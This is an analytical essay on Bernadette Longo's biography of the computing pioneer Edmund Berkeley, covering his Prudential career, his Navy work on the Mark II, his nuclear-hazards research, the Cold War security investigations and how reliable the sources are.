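# Bernadette Longo's Biography of Edmund Berkeley

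## The book, its argument and its sources

Edmund Callis Berkeley (1909–1988) was an American mathematician who worked first as an actuary, calculating risks and premiums for insurers, and later as a writer, publisher and designer of small computers. In 1947 he helped found the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for people who work with computers. Two years later he published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, one of the first books to explain computers to general readers, and from 1951 he edited and published *Computers and Automation*, a magazine for computer professionals. He also campaigned for nuclear disarmament. He believed that people who build computers have a duty, which he called social responsibility, to consider what others will do with the machines and to act on the answer.

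The main scholarly study of Edmund Berkeley is Bernadette Longo's 222-page biography, *Edmund Berkeley and the Social Responsibility of Computer Professionals* (2015), which the ACM published. Longo teaches at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and had earlier written a history of technical writing. In *On the Procrustean Bed* (2013), she gave a workshop of historians an early version of the introduction and one chapter. This 2013 draft sets out the book's argument at length.

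### Berkeley's career

Berkeley graduated in mathematics from Harvard in June 1930, eight months after the stock market crash, hoping to become what he called a creative mathematician. Longo writes in the 2013 draft that his parents urged him to do something safer, and he became an actuarial clerk at the Mutual Life Insurance Company in New York. In 1934 he inherited a little over $8,000, toured ten European countries, including the Soviet Union, and returned to a job at Prudential Insurance in Newark. He joined the Navy in 1942, and it eventually posted him to Howard Aiken's computation laboratory at Harvard, where he worked on the Mark II, a calculator that used relays (electrically operated switches).

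Back at Prudential after the war, Berkeley spent about two-thirds of his time on how the company could use the new electronic equipment. He left in 1948, after Prudential had stopped his research on the hazard of nuclear war, and went into business for himself. The archivists' notes in SNAC's *Berkeley, Edmund Callis*, an entry in an online directory of archival collections, describe a small firm whose work ranged from correspondence courses and teaching machines to actuarial advice and book reviews. Its magazine began as a quarterly list of organisations that worked on computing machinery. Its office manager, Patrick McGovern, went on to found the research company International Data Corporation. Berkeley did not refuse all military money, since he also consulted part-time on a Navy project in computer-assisted explanation.

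### Logic, kits and fewer wars

In *Edmund Berkeley, computers, and modern methods of thinking*, Longo (2004) traced how Berkeley applied symbolic logic to the design of relay computers, especially machines for the insurance industry. Symbolic logic represents statements and their connections (and, or, not, if) as symbols that one can manipulate by rule. Suppose an insurer pays a claim if the premium has arrived (P) and the policy has not lapsed (¬L). This condition is written P ∧ ¬L, and relays can evaluate it. Two switches in a row pass current only when both are closed ("and"), two switches side by side pass current when either is closed ("or"), and a switch that opens when current reaches its relay gives "not". A P switch in line with a reversed L switch will therefore light a lamp in exactly the cases where the insurer should pay.

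According to the publisher's summary of Longo's biography, Berkeley believed that computers reasoning by symbolic logic could help people make more rational decisions, and that better reasoning would bring better social conditions and fewer large-scale wars. Universities and government agencies could barely afford computers in the 1950s, so he sold simple ones to ordinary Americans by post. In the 2013 draft, Longo gives the price of a robot kit as $20. Berkeley expected people who built the kits to learn logic and sound reasoning, apply both to social questions, and choose what was good for humanity. The archivists whose notes appear in SNAC trace nearly everything he did, from publishing and teaching machines to an interest in water fluoridation, to the belief that the nuclear threat would end if the common man could think logically.

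This programme depends on the doubtful assumption that people who reason well will also choose well. People can use logic to work out what follows from a set of premises, but not to choose their aims. Berkeley had seen evidence against the assumption, since Longo notes in the 2013 draft that he watched computer scientists turn increasingly to weapons work. These scientists presumably knew more logic than any buyer of a $20 kit.

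In 1947 Berkeley presented the idea for the first of his small machines, a very simple mechanical brain, to the Association for Symbolic Logic in New York. He then devoted the third chapter of *Giant Brains* to it, using it to introduce readers to the circuits in the very large machines. He called it Simon, after Simple Simon of the nursery rhyme. Construction started in 1949, and a mechanic, William Porter, finished the machine in April 1950 with Robert Jensen and Andrew Vall, two graduate students of electrical engineering at Columbia University. SNAC lists the products that followed as Geniacs, Brainiacs and Tyniacs. The small machines also included Squee, a robot squirrel, which the historian Paul Ceruzzi had seen in person before he encouraged Longo to write the biography.

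The publisher's summary describes *Giant Brains* as the first explanation of computers for general readers, while the archivists call it one of the first.

### Longo's thesis

The introduction, in both the printed book and the 2013 draft, has a section called "The Myth of Autonomy", about the myth that science runs by its own rules, outside politics. In the 2013 draft, Longo takes this ideal from the sociologist Edward Shils, who wrote in 1956 that the truth of a scientific proposition has nothing to do with the loyalty of the person who asserts it. She contrasts Shils with the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a community of insiders decides what counts as acceptable knowledge. Her main case is the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance after a hearing in 1954. Longo follows the sociologist Charles Thorpe in reading that hearing as a contest over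 what political role scientists may have. She concludes that scientists never work in a free and open society of their own, and she places Berkeley's story within the tension between physical truths and political values.

The step that relies on Kuhn is weaker than the one that relies on Oppenheimer. Kuhn's insiders are other scientists, and scientists policing their own discipline is different from the state policing it. Oppenheimer's hearing does show the state at work. But it changed who could advise the government and see secret documents, and it didn't make any proposition of physics true or false, so Shils could have accepted every fact of the case. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that politics settles who may do scientific work, for whom, and what they may tell the public. That is enough for a biography of Berkeley, whose quarrels were about the uses of computers and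 hardly ever about how they work.

The second part of the thesis is that Berkeley's populist idea of computing in the public interest "did not prevail", as the publisher's summary puts it. Small, cheap computers for ordinary people did eventually arrive, in enormous numbers, but his prediction about how owning one would affect people's judgement was wrong.

Longo adds in the 2013 draft that historians largely left Berkeley out of the history of computing. She compares him with Doug Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. Both men thought that people and machines working together could save the world. People may have found Engelbart kooky, but he became a hero of computer history. Longo thinks Berkeley was punished for his ideas and Engelbart rewarded for his because they lived in different times.

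This seems underargued. Engelbart was only about sixteen years younger, and the two careers overlapped for decades, so "the times" would have to mean something more specific, such as what a man risked by attacking weapons work in the early Cold War. Longo's 2013 draft also does not weigh a more mundane explanation, that later computer makers copied Engelbart's devices, while Berkeley's best-known machine was a teaching model. Nor did the profession forget Berkeley altogether. The IEEE Computer Society's *Edmund C. Berkeley* (1995), an entry in a dictionary of computer pioneers, lists in its bibliography biographical notices from 1988 in the ACM's journal and in the *Annals of the History of Computing*. Longo's claim holds up better outside the profession.

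### From metaphors to a life

The biography grew out of a study of the language people use for computers. In the preface, Longo recalls asking, some fifteen years earlier, how that language has shaped what people think humans and machines can be to each other. She looked at the metaphors in use as computers moved from military to civilian work after the Second World War, and settled on two, "brain" and "robot". The historian Steve Lubar then pointed her to Berkeley, who wrote *Giant Brains*, and suggested that somebody should write his life. Longo also published on her original subject. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, lists her 2007 article on robots and metaphors and her 2021 book, *Words and Power*, on computers and language in the Cold War.

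The printed book has eight chapters.

| Chapter | Years | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Modern Methods of Thinking | 1927–1941 | Actuarial training, marriage, symbolic logic in insurance |
| 2. Navy Assignment at the Harvard Computation Lab | 1944–1946 | Aiken's laboratory and the conflict inside it |
| 3. Establishing Open Communication Channels for Technology Development | 1945–1948 | Prudential's interest in computers, a new professional association, "future catastrophe hazards" |
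| 4. Robots and Giant Brains | 1942–1961 | Talk of machines as human, the popular book, the small machines |
| 5. National Security Investigations | 1948–1955 | The Rosenberg and Oppenheimer cases, unnamed sources, constitutional rights |
| 6. Engineering Peace | 1948–1970 | Berkeley Enterprises, weapons engineering, nuclear disarmament |
| 7. A Denunciation of Killing Devices | 1952–1972 | Peaceful uses of computers, "the conscience of the computer industry" |
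| 8. The Remaking of Man | 1973–1987 | Taking stock of a life |

Only the first three chapters are in chronological order. Longo arranges the rest by theme, and four chapters cover 1955. This makes each conflict easy to follow but separates things that happened to Berkeley at the same time. The printed book begins with Berkeley as a student and an actuary, whereas Chapter 1 of the 2013 draft opened in August 1972 with his speech against military computing at the ACM's anniversary dinner. Readers of the draft therefore learn of the rupture first and see his life as leading up to it.

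### What the sources can show

Longo worked on the biography for fifteen years, mostly in archives. The largest collection, the Berkeley papers, is at the Charles Babbage Institute at the University of Minnesota and consists of his own files from 1923 to 1988. Yost (2022), as the institute's director, told a mailing list of computing historians that the papers fill about ninety boxes and cover his computing, anti-nuclear and other work. The institute also has a Brainiac, and its ACM records include material on Berkeley. The papers seem to have arrived in at least two lots. The curator Deborah Douglas wrote in the same exchange that the MIT Museum had recently acquired some of Berkeley's games from his son's estate, and that most of the papers had gone to the institute, which already had material from Berkeley himself. If these transfers were recent in 2022, the second lot probably arrived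 too late for Longo's book, which was published in 2015.

Files of this kind are good evidence of what Berkeley wrote, what others wrote to him, and when. Longo's 2013 draft, for example, quotes letters about the ACM's 1958 committee on social responsibility from both Berkeley and colleagues who disagreed with him. The files are much poorer evidence of what Prudential's vice-presidents or the ACM's Council said when he was not present. The archivists warn in SNAC that some of the people associated with Berkeley Enterprises never existed, because Berkeley published under invented names such as Neil D. MacDonald. A historian could therefore mistake an article by MacDonald for support from a colleague.

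Longo visited the Harvard University Archives in 2003 for material on how Harvard taught mathematics in the 1920s, and the archivists also found the reports that Berkeley wrote for his fellow alumni. His 1955 report became the main source for the account of his early life in the 2013 draft, where eight of the first twelve notes cite it. The report is lively and quotable, but it is Berkeley's own account, and in it he told his classmates that he no longer spoke out as freely as he used to, because of Senator Joseph McCarthy and "guilt by association". For instance, the passage Longo quotes about his leaving Prudential mentions a change of vice-presidents but not nuclear war.

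The archivist at Phillips Exeter Academy, Berkeley's boarding school in New Hampshire, found a diary from his years there. Longo says in the preface that no material from the diary appears directly in the book, though it informed her portrait of his character. She is candid about this, but readers cannot check that part of the portrait. The Smithsonian collections in Washington, which supported the original work on metaphors, also hold press cuttings on the 1972 speech.

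Archivists at the Smithsonian suggested that Longo request Berkeley's Federal Bureau of Investigation file under the Freedom of Information Act. The file took some time to arrive, and it persuaded her that the political setting mattered greatly to Berkeley's work. Such a file has a great advantage over the Berkeley papers because Berkeley had no hand in compiling it. It can show that investigators took an interest in him, when they did, and what informants alleged, but not whether the allegations were true. Agencies commonly black out informants' names before release, which makes the allegations hard to test. None of the 86 notes in the 2013 draft cites the file, so its contribution appears only in the printed book.

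On 19 February 2012, Longo spoke with Eric Weiss, the toastmaster at the 1972 dinner. Weiss recalled a remark he had overheard Berkeley make to his wife at the end of the evening. Nearly forty years had passed, and nobody else is on record as having heard it. Weiss also wrote two of the published accounts that the 2013 draft relies on for the dinner, so several of its citations go back to one witness. The trade paper *Computerworld* provides a check, since it reported the speech on its front page the month of the dinner.

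Sources on Berkeley often contain small errors. The 2013 draft gives his birthday as 20 March 1909, the biographical entry *Edmund C. Berkeley* gives 21 March, and one of the archival guides gives 22 February. In the draft, Longo also attributes a sentence about thermonuclear war to Whitney Harris, a lawyer on the prosecution staff at the Nuremberg trials, and three pages later attributes nearly the same words to his chief, Justice Robert Jackson. This inconsistency is understandable in a working paper, but it is a reason to check quotations from the draft against the printed book.

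### Publisher, reviewers and later users

The ACM deserves credit for publishing a life of a founder who had denounced it, with a chapter entitled "A Denunciation of Killing Devices". The circle around the book was small. Its area editor, Thomas Misa, worked at the University of Minnesota, which holds the Berkeley papers. In the preface Longo thanks several historians of computing, including Ceruzzi and Lubar, for their early support, and recalls that Elisabeth Kaplan of the Charles Babbage Institute told her where the papers had come from. Several of the people best placed to judge the book had therefore helped to make it possible, though none of this suggests that anyone softened the text. Yost, who called the book "insightful" in 2022, also had a connection to it, since he directed the institute with the papers.

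An outside review would therefore be valuable, but none has been found. Beebe's (2025) listing of the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* does not rule one out, because it omits the book titles from most of the review columns for 2016 and 2017. Longo's later book has received more visible attention, with a review of *Words and Power* (2024) in the April issue of *Technology and Culture*.

Other scholars have worked directly from the papers. Roach (2024), in *Edmund Berkeley (1909-1988)*, describes Berkeley's 1965 correspondence with Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, an early program that held typed conversations. Weizenbaum apparently sent Berkeley an example of the strong emotions that talking to the program could stir up. Berkeley had his own interest in such programs, having helped create one that played an elevator operator and could chat about the weather. Rebecca Roach,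 who teaches literature at the University of Birmingham, found the exchange while writing a history of computers as machines that talk. She presents Berkeley as someone who saw early that the social and psychological effects of computing would matter as much as its technical powers, and who wrote about privacy and surveillance well before they became common worries. This agrees with Longo's portrait and gives it some independent support, since Roach works from the documents and does not mention the biography. Roach also says that Berkeley's name is unfamiliar to many today, roughly as Longo had said eleven years earlier.

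Interest in *Giant Brains* as a book has grown separately. Evan Koblentz, a writer at Longo's institute, started the exchange in which Yost described the papers by asking who had changed computing by writing about it. He named Berkeley, Ada Lovelace and Vannevar Bush. The historian Lee Vinsel replied that W. Patrick McCray was writing a history of computing since the Second World War through a set of books, arguing that such writing shaped how people experienced and thought about computers. Longo had begun from much the same idea when she looked for the words "brain" and "robot".

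## The conflict with Prudential

For much of Berkeley's time at Prudential, his superiors let him pursue projects far outside ordinary actuarial work. They paid for research on logic and computers before they stopped him from studying nuclear war, so a general dislike of new ideas does not explain the ban well.

### Symbolic logic in an insurance office

An insurer's manuals are full of rules with several conditions, such as those on who may buy a policy or what happens when a premium is late. At Harvard, Berkeley had become fascinated by Boolean algebra, the branch of symbolic logic that treats "and", "or" and "not" as operations much like plus and times. *Making Computers Logical* (Sugimoto, 2010) traces his use of it in insurance to a handwritten memorandum of January 1937 about tabulating the conditions of insurance contracts on IBM's punched-card machines. That October he published a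 42-page paper on the subject for actuaries. He thought this useful knowledge was "waiting for a popularizer".

The following example is an illustration, not one of Berkeley's. Suppose a manual tells clerks to send an application to the company's doctors in either of two cases:

- the applicant is over 50 and wants more than $10,000 of cover;
- the applicant is over 50, wants $10,000 or less, and has a past refusal from another insurer.

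Let A stand for "over 50", B for "wants more than $10,000" and C for "has a past refusal". The rule is then (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B ∧ C), which simplifies in three steps.

1. A occurs in both cases, so move it outside: A ∧ (B ∨ (¬B ∧ C)).
2. Spread the "or" over the inner bracket: A ∧ ((B ∨ ¬B) ∧ (B ∨ C)).
3. B ∨ ¬B is always true, so drop it: A ∧ (B ∨ C).

Under the short rule, the doctors should see anyone over 50 who either wants a large sum or has been refused before. This rule gives the same answer as the long one in all eight combinations of the three conditions, but uses three tests instead of five. Staff who sort punched cards one condition at a time would run them through the machine fewer times.

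The algebra can also be used to find contradictions. Suppose another page of the manual requires clerks to issue a policy at once to anyone without a past refusal (¬C). Both rules apply when A ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ ¬C, which reduces to A ∧ B ∧ ¬C. Clerks therefore have conflicting orders for every applicant over 50 who wants a large sum and has no past refusal, and somebody at the company would still have to decide which order to keep. Berkeley suggested to the mathematician Claude Shannon that symbolic logic could expose such contradictions, as well as redundancies, in laws and insurance contracts.

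Shannon had shown in a 1938 paper that Boolean algebra describes switching circuits. Berkeley learned the details around the time he visited Bell Telephone Laboratories in July 1941, and in September he brought Shannon and George Stibitz, who worked on Bell's relay calculators, to Prudential for several hours of discussion. They told him that an insurance machine would need to compare numbers and make tables, which Bell's existing calculator was not designed to do. Stibitz and the circuit builders then moved to war work. In February 1942 an employee of General Electric, another possible supplier, asked whether Prudential would pay between $100,000 and $250,000 for a new machine. Berkeley said it would if the savings were large enough, because it already spent about that much on punched-card equipment every year.

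The interest in logic continued after the war. In 1947 two Harvard students, Theodore Kalin and William Burkhart, built a machine with 85 relays that checked every combination of the conditions in a logical problem. It could check all 128 combinations of seven conditions in a minute and a quarter. Berkeley saw that it could help Prudential draft clauses and contracts, and Kalin demonstrated it there that September. According to Sugimoto, the methods department rented it for more than a year.

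### Job 42

Berkeley returned to Prudential from the Navy in 1946 as a methods analyst, whose job was to find cheaper ways of doing office work. He asked for time to study what current science could offer the company. According to Akera's *Edmund Berkeley and the Origins of ACM* (2007), second vice-president Harry Volk agreed and assigned him the investigation as Job 42. Volk had been receiving Berkeley's reports on logic since 1941, so he knew what kind of work to expect.

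The early reports dealt with devices such as the fax machine, but the focus soon shifted to computers. Between August and December 1946, Berkeley made sixty visits to discuss how insurers could use them. In November he drafted specifications, including a requirement that the machine run overnight unattended. On 6 December he used a Bell relay calculator to calculate the cost of changing a policy, and claimed that nobody had run an insurance problem on such a machine before.

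JoAnne Yates, a historian at MIT's Sloan School of Management, studied this work years before Longo published on Berkeley. Yates (1993), in *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry*, placed it in the industry's long history of using punched cards, and Yates (1997), in *Early interactions between the life insurance and computer industries*, devoted an article to Berkeley. Like Longo, she relied heavily on the Berkeley papers, but she also used a manufacturer's records at the Hagley Museum in Delaware. Unlike Longo, she wanted to know how customers influenced the design of computers, and she was not particularly interested in Berkeley as a man of conscience.

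Berkeley recommended that Prudential start with premium billing. He calculated that an electronic machine would save 230,000 hours of labour a year on 11.22 million billing records, worth about a quarter of a million dollars before the cost of the machine. Some historians have linked the company's interest in computers to the Guertin Act, which forced insurers to recalculate their rates, but Yates found no mention of that task in Berkeley's papers from the period. The choice of task mattered for the machine's design, because billing needs very little arithmetic but an enormous amount of reading and printing. A fast processor would have been little use to Prudential without equally serious work on input and output.

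Engineering Research Associates, Raytheon and the Electronic Control Company all sent proposals. Berkeley preferred the Electronic Control Company, the small firm of J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had built the wartime computer ENIAC. It alone had offered to visit and survey Prudential's problems free of charge. Its processor could also access a stored number in under 2 milliseconds, when he had specified 20. But the firm planned to keep all the data on magnetic tape, and Berkeley wanted a medium that clerks could also read, so that they could check it. The later purchase contract included converters between cards and tape. Yates sees this as a clear case of an insurer pushing a manufacturer to build something it had not planned.

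In a confidential memorandum of May 1947, Berkeley argued that IBM earned too much from punched cards to replace them quickly, and that it had a record of delaying or suppressing new devices. He expected IBM to take at least four or five years to produce a modern electronic machine. He also wrote that the Eckert–Mauchly equipment would cost less than half a year's rent on Prudential's IBM machines, apart from the one-time cost of converting the records.

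His superiors also had to consider Prudential's investment in its existing machines and in training people to use them, and the risk of offending the supplier its offices depended on. Prudential also owned IBM shares, and Berkeley's notes for a meeting that month mention that the shares might fall in value and that IBM might have influence with Prudential's board. Akera calls the executives' concerns about equipment and suppliers "quite reasonable" and describes Berkeley's memos as sounding more and more like sales material. Berkeley had also borrowed a mathematician and a machine supervisor for his studies without explicit permission.

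Even so, he mostly got what he wanted. In August 1947 Prudential signed a $20,000 contract with Eckert and Mauchly to study and develop the machine that became the Univac. They missed one deadline after another, but in 1948 Prudential still agreed to buy a Univac for $150,000, for delivery in June 1950. Remington Rand bought the struggling firm in 1950, realised the price was much too low, and in 1951 threatened a long lawsuit to get out of the contract.

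Prudential therefore never installed the machine that Berkeley had recommended. The IEEE Computer Society biography credits him with studies that led to the purchase of a Univac, but they led only to a contract. Sugimoto mistakenly states that Prudential introduced one in 1947. Berkeley was roughly right about IBM, which brought out its first electronic scientific computer in 1953. He was much too optimistic about its competitors, and the cautious executives were closer to right on that point.

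### The hazards project

Sometime after he returned from the Navy, Berkeley also worked on what the archivists call a "hazards project" to identify the greatest hazards of modern life. The research convinced him that nuclear war was the greatest. The archivists do not say how he compared the hazards, but the basic mathematics of life insurance may explain why an actuary would put nuclear war first.

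A life insurer can predict its claims because most deaths are independent of each other. If a million policyholders each have a 1% chance of dying in a given year, the insurer should expect 10,000 deaths. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the total strays from its average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so claims will hardly ever be more than a few per cent off. But if a single attack kills 5% of the policyholders, the insurer faces another 50,000 claims at once, five years' worth, and selling more policies in the same cities only makes the problem worse. A large war could also destroy much of the property behind the company's investments.

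Other insurers worried about deaths on this scale. Green (1954), in *Concentration of Risk and the Catastrophic Accident Hazard*, quoted a report in which John Hancock told its policyholders that it had bought cover from Lloyd's against peacetime disasters such as hurricanes, explosions and earthquakes. The British insurer Sun Life Assurance Society calculated that one atom bomb on London would cost it £750,000. According to TIME's *Economics Calculation*, it responded by excluding atom bomb deaths from future policies.

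Sun Life's exclusion clause shows that an insurer could agree with Berkeley about the size of the danger and still differ widely from him on how to respond. Such a clause protects the company and leaves it no pressing business reason to study nuclear war further, but it does nothing for the policyholders. Berkeley had concluded that the hazard threatened everyone. Whether Prudential's executives reasoned as an insurer with such a clause might is unknown.

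Prudential abandoned the project and forbade Berkeley to continue it even in his own time. The only motive on record comes from archivists' notes in SNAC, not from Prudential. They say the company feared the work would reflect badly on it. This is plausible, since an insurer depends on people's confidence in the future and would hardly want one of its research staff to become known for predicting mass death. But that fear justifies much less than the company did. An employer may choose what research to fund and may ask an employee not to use its name. Prudential also claimed control over what Berkeley studied at home.

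The evidence for the ban is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. The catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Edmund C. Berkeley papers* describes the ban in nearly the same words as the guide to the larger collection in Minnesota, so the two probably count as one source. According to a shorter archival note in SNAC, Berkeley left after the company abandoned the project. Yates's 1993 paper and Akera's article, both based on Berkeley's files, do not mention the project. Neither is about his politics, so the omission is only weak evidence against the ban.

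### Why Berkeley resigned

According to the archivists, Berkeley resigned because he felt a duty to work against nuclear war and Prudential forbade it. In his 1955 report to his Harvard classmates, Berkeley instead blamed the change of vice-presidents, which he said had led to "extensive curtailment" of his work on electronic equipment, the most satisfying work he had ever had. Given his wariness of McCarthy, he may have left out the dispute over his antiwar work.

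Akera's evidence shows that the vice-presidents were more than a cover story. Volk left the firm, and his successor, F. Bruce Gerhard, was less sympathetic. In private papers from the summer of 1948, not meant for his classmates, Berkeley complained that the "philosophy of Gerhard is hard to deal with in this sort of a job". On 29 June he drew up a proposal to leave in July, and he resigned that month. By then, delays on the Eckert–Mauchly contract had also damaged his standing.

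The dates complicate this explanation too. The memos that Yates and Akera cite went to Volk in February 1947 and to Gerhard by mid-March, more than a year before the resignation. In between, Berkeley became chief research consultant and Prudential signed the contract he had asked for, so Gerhard evidently did not shut down the computer work on arrival. The company also kept it going after Berkeley left. The historian Nancy Stern dates its agreement to buy the Univac to December 1948, five months later. Gerhard probably curtailed only Berkeley's part in the work.

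Berkeley had been thinking of leaving since December 1946, before Gerhard became his superior. That month he sketched a plan for a consulting firm called E.C. Berkeley and Associates, which would advise on clerical procedures, actuarial methods and machinery for handling information. He also planned to resell office machines, and listed a book called "Giant Brains" among his projects. The obstacles he wrote down included a lack of enthusiasm, which he blamed on "Prudential hold". He had a wife and two children, and the salary was secure. Akera describes no peace work in the plan, so Berkeley must have had reasons for setting up the business besides opposing nuclear war, the motive the archivists suggest.

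In the 2013 draft, Longo quotes the class report and gives no other reason for the resignation. In the printed book, she also covers the other subject, in a section called "Future Catastrophe Hazards" at the end of the chapter on 1945–1948. The section's title does not show which explanation she favours.

Both explanations are probably true. The electronic equipment took up only about two-thirds of his time, which left room for the hazards project. Gerhard may have been responsible for both decisions, although there is no source for who imposed the ban. Most likely, Berkeley had wanted to leave for eighteen months, the job became less enjoyable under Gerhard, and the ban ruled out the compromise of keeping his salary and studying nuclear war in the evenings. He told his classmates that after resigning he could, for the first time, "call my soul my own", which suggests that he left over more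 than the loss of an interesting assignment.

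## The conflict with the military and the security state

Berkeley had helped to develop a weapons computer before he left Prudential and took up the campaign against nuclear war. The Navy first assigned him to its inspector's office in Newark, where he supervised the distribution of supplies, and later gave him work that suited a mathematician.

### A monitor in Aiken's laboratory

In an interview in the *Computer Oral History Collection* (Hopper and Merzbach, 1969), Grace Hopper, one of Aiken's wartime programmers at Harvard, explained how Berkeley came to the laboratory. The Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren, Virginia, was paying for the Mark II and sent Berkeley, then a lieutenant commander, to monitor the project.

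Dahlgren wanted the machine for ballistics. Gunners use a range table to look up how far a shell will travel at each angle of the barrel. In a vacuum, a shell fired at speed v and angle θ would land at a distance of v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Air resistance makes this formula inaccurate, because drag changes with the shell's speed and height. To calculate the range, one has to divide the flight into short steps and, at each step, work out the drag and adjust the speed and position. Suppose a flight takes 200 steps with ten multiplications each. The Mark II needed three-quarters of a second per multiplication, so doing them one after another would take 25 minutes, and a full table requires many flights.

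Aiken's staff built the Mark II from relays because they were in a hurry. Hopper recalled that nobody knew when the war would end, the need for computation was desperate, and ENIAC's electronics were still experimental. The design was more advanced than the parts, since the machine consisted of two complete computers that could work separately or together, and it could keep calculating while it printed. Hopper thought people had forgotten all this because everyone was soon busy with electronic machines.

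Berkeley's one large contribution to military computing, his work on the Mark II, came too late for the war and was used for Cold War weapons instead. In March 1948, two years after he went on inactive duty, The Harvard Crimson reported that the 25-ton calculator had arrived at Dahlgren, where it would produce range tables for new shells and rockets.

Berkeley later called the posting "a really stimulating experience", but Hopper remembered friction. Berkeley took notes whenever he spoke to Aiken, which drove Aiken crazy. After Aiken forbade it, Berkeley wrote down each conversation at his desk afterward. He also date-stamped everything, and one day the crew stole the stamp and used it on a whole roll of toilet paper in the men's room.

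Hopper told this as a funny story, but the ban on notes was serious. Berkeley was there to monitor the contractor for the customer, which would be hard to do without recording what he was told. Hopper was also one of Aiken's people, speaking some 24 years later. The printed biography has a section called "Conflict inside the Harvard Lab", though the heading does not name the parties. Aiken and Berkeley certainly disagreed after the war about the larger question of forming an association of computer people. Berkeley wanted one, but Aiken thought it was too early and, according to Hopper, was "dead against ACM for quite a while".

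### The investigations of 1948–1955

Longo's chapter on the national security investigations has sections called "Defense Against Unnamed Sources" and "Questions of Constitutional Rights". In the 2013 draft, Longo says that hearings in "secured rooms" affected many people less famous than Oppenheimer, and gives Berkeley as her example, which implies that he had a hearing of some kind. No openly available source records what prompted the inquiry, what the informants alleged, how Berkeley answered or how the case ended. Longo writes in the draft that Berkeley's principles came at a "high price" over his career, but she does not connect this to a particular investigation.

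The personnel security system Berkeley faced was large. Brown (1955), in *The Operation of Personnel Security Programs*, counted five federal programmes, one of which covered 2.4 million civilian government employees. Brown singled out the security officer as a new and powerful figure in government.

Unnamed accusers are a particular problem in a system of this size. Someone who knows who accused him can show that the accuser bears a grudge or has mistaken him for somebody else. Otherwise he can only deny the charge and offer evidence of his good character. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of those 2.4 million employees is a spy, there are 240 spies. If the checks catch all of them but also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, they flag about 24,000 innocent people, and only about one suspect in a hundred is guilty. An allegation is then a reason to investigate further but very poor grounds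 for a verdict, so it is very important that the accused can test it.

For similar reasons, little can be inferred about a person from the existence of an FBI file on them. The Church Committee's *Domestic Intelligence in the Cold War Era*, from a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, found that the Bureau did not cut back its domestic intelligence work after 1945, that its investigations were broad, and that it was largely free of effective outside supervision. Longo calls her decision to request Berkeley's file "pivotal", but the openly available part of her preface does not report what was in it.

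### Oppenheimer and the argument over secrecy

Longo reads Oppenheimer's hearing as a contest over the political role of scientists and uses it to explain what was at stake in such cases. She takes from Shils's *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956) the idea that the scientific community is a small model of the free society. She also cites a remark by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who introduced a later edition of the book, that secrecy is a form of regulation. Officials decide what the public may know, and the public has almost no say.

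The comparison with Oppenheimer has a serious weakness. Oppenheimer was the government's foremost scientific adviser, and when officials withdrew his clearance they removed an opponent of the hydrogen bomb from the discussions about it. Berkeley had no comparable influence to lose, and a clearance was of little use to him because he did not want to see secrets. The state could still damage his reputation and his business, since he needed customers as a computer consultant and many people in the field did government work.

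Longo also contrasts Oppenheimer's public downfall with hearings held out of sight, but Oppenheimer's hearing was closed too. The public learned the details when the Atomic Energy Commission published the transcript, so anyone can read the case against him and judge it. Berkeley's case has no published transcript. The comparison is most useful for showing how investigators treated a man's friends and opinions as evidence about whether to trust him, which Berkeley complained of in 1955.

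The government had real reasons for secrecy. Longo accepts that Soviet expansion threatened American security and that members of the American Communist Party might pass on atomic secrets. Secret material also went missing. *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ*, a press report on government security cases, describes Petersen, an employee of the National Security Agency, which deciphered foreign codes. He had passed a loyalty check under President Truman. Highly classified material disappeared from the agency's files, and the FBI took over the case.

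Berkeley believed that governments would find it easier to cooperate if scientists shared their knowledge openly. Many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb reached a similar position for a more practical reason. They favoured international control because they expected other countries to work out how to build one within a few years, whatever the United States kept secret. Secrecy also slowed ordinary research. Hopper and Merzbach discussed how classified contracts had isolated computer builders from each other during the war. When the builders finally met at Harvard, Hopper said, they hardly stopped talking. She thought much of the progress of the next few years came from that exchange, though she couldn't trace any particular result to it.

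These are good arguments for sharing scientific principles, which a rival can discover independently, but they are much weaker for codebreaking. A government that learns that someone is reading its messages can change the code, and the work loses its value. Berkeley was writing about codebreaking when he explained his own attitude to secrets.

### What Berkeley said in public

In January 1952 Berkeley published an article on machine "intelligence" in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. He thought the military deciphering machine had become wonderfully good at dealing with the meaning of words, but wrote that people like himself, who "do not wish to be contaminated with classified information", knew very little about it.

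This sentence is about secrecy and contains no objection to war, though the IEEE Computer Society biography quotes it as evidence of Berkeley's pacifism. He also had a practical reason to avoid secrets. He made his living by explaining computers to the public, and anyone who learns secrets about a subject has to be careful afterwards about everything he says on it. He may also have made a principle of doing without a clearance because he had little chance of getting one, if investigators were already interested in him by 1952, as the dates of Longo's chapter allow.

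By 1955 Berkeley said he was more guarded. In a class report, he blamed McCarthy for his caution, but also wrote that he was for the underdog and against people "who push them around". He was convinced that the Russians would never start a shooting war with the United States. He thought they could win the next hundred years just by letting Americans go on watching television.

Longo says that Berkeley chose terms he hoped would not arouse suspicion about his loyalty. If so, he chose badly, because a cheerful forecast of Soviet victory was among the remarks most likely to interest an investigator in 1955. McCarthy's own power had already collapsed, since the Senate had censured him the previous December, but Berkeley also named "some other people", and the security programmes did not depend on one senator. He evidently felt that speaking out was risky but did so anyway, at least to his Harvard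 classmates. What he left out is unknown. In the same report he wished for a return to "free, honorable, and friendly discussion", in which people could say what they thought without punishment.

### SANE and the dispute of 1960

Three years later Berkeley was campaigning openly. In 1958, the year his editorials on weapons work began to appear, he became involved with the Committee for a SANE Nuclear Policy, which wanted to end nuclear tests and was led by Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*. Time's *The Atom* listed some of the committee's eminent supporters, including the theologian Paul Tillich and the librettist Oscar Hammerstein. It also described the committee's leading scientist, the chemist Linus Pauling, as a longtime supporter of "Communist-line fronts".

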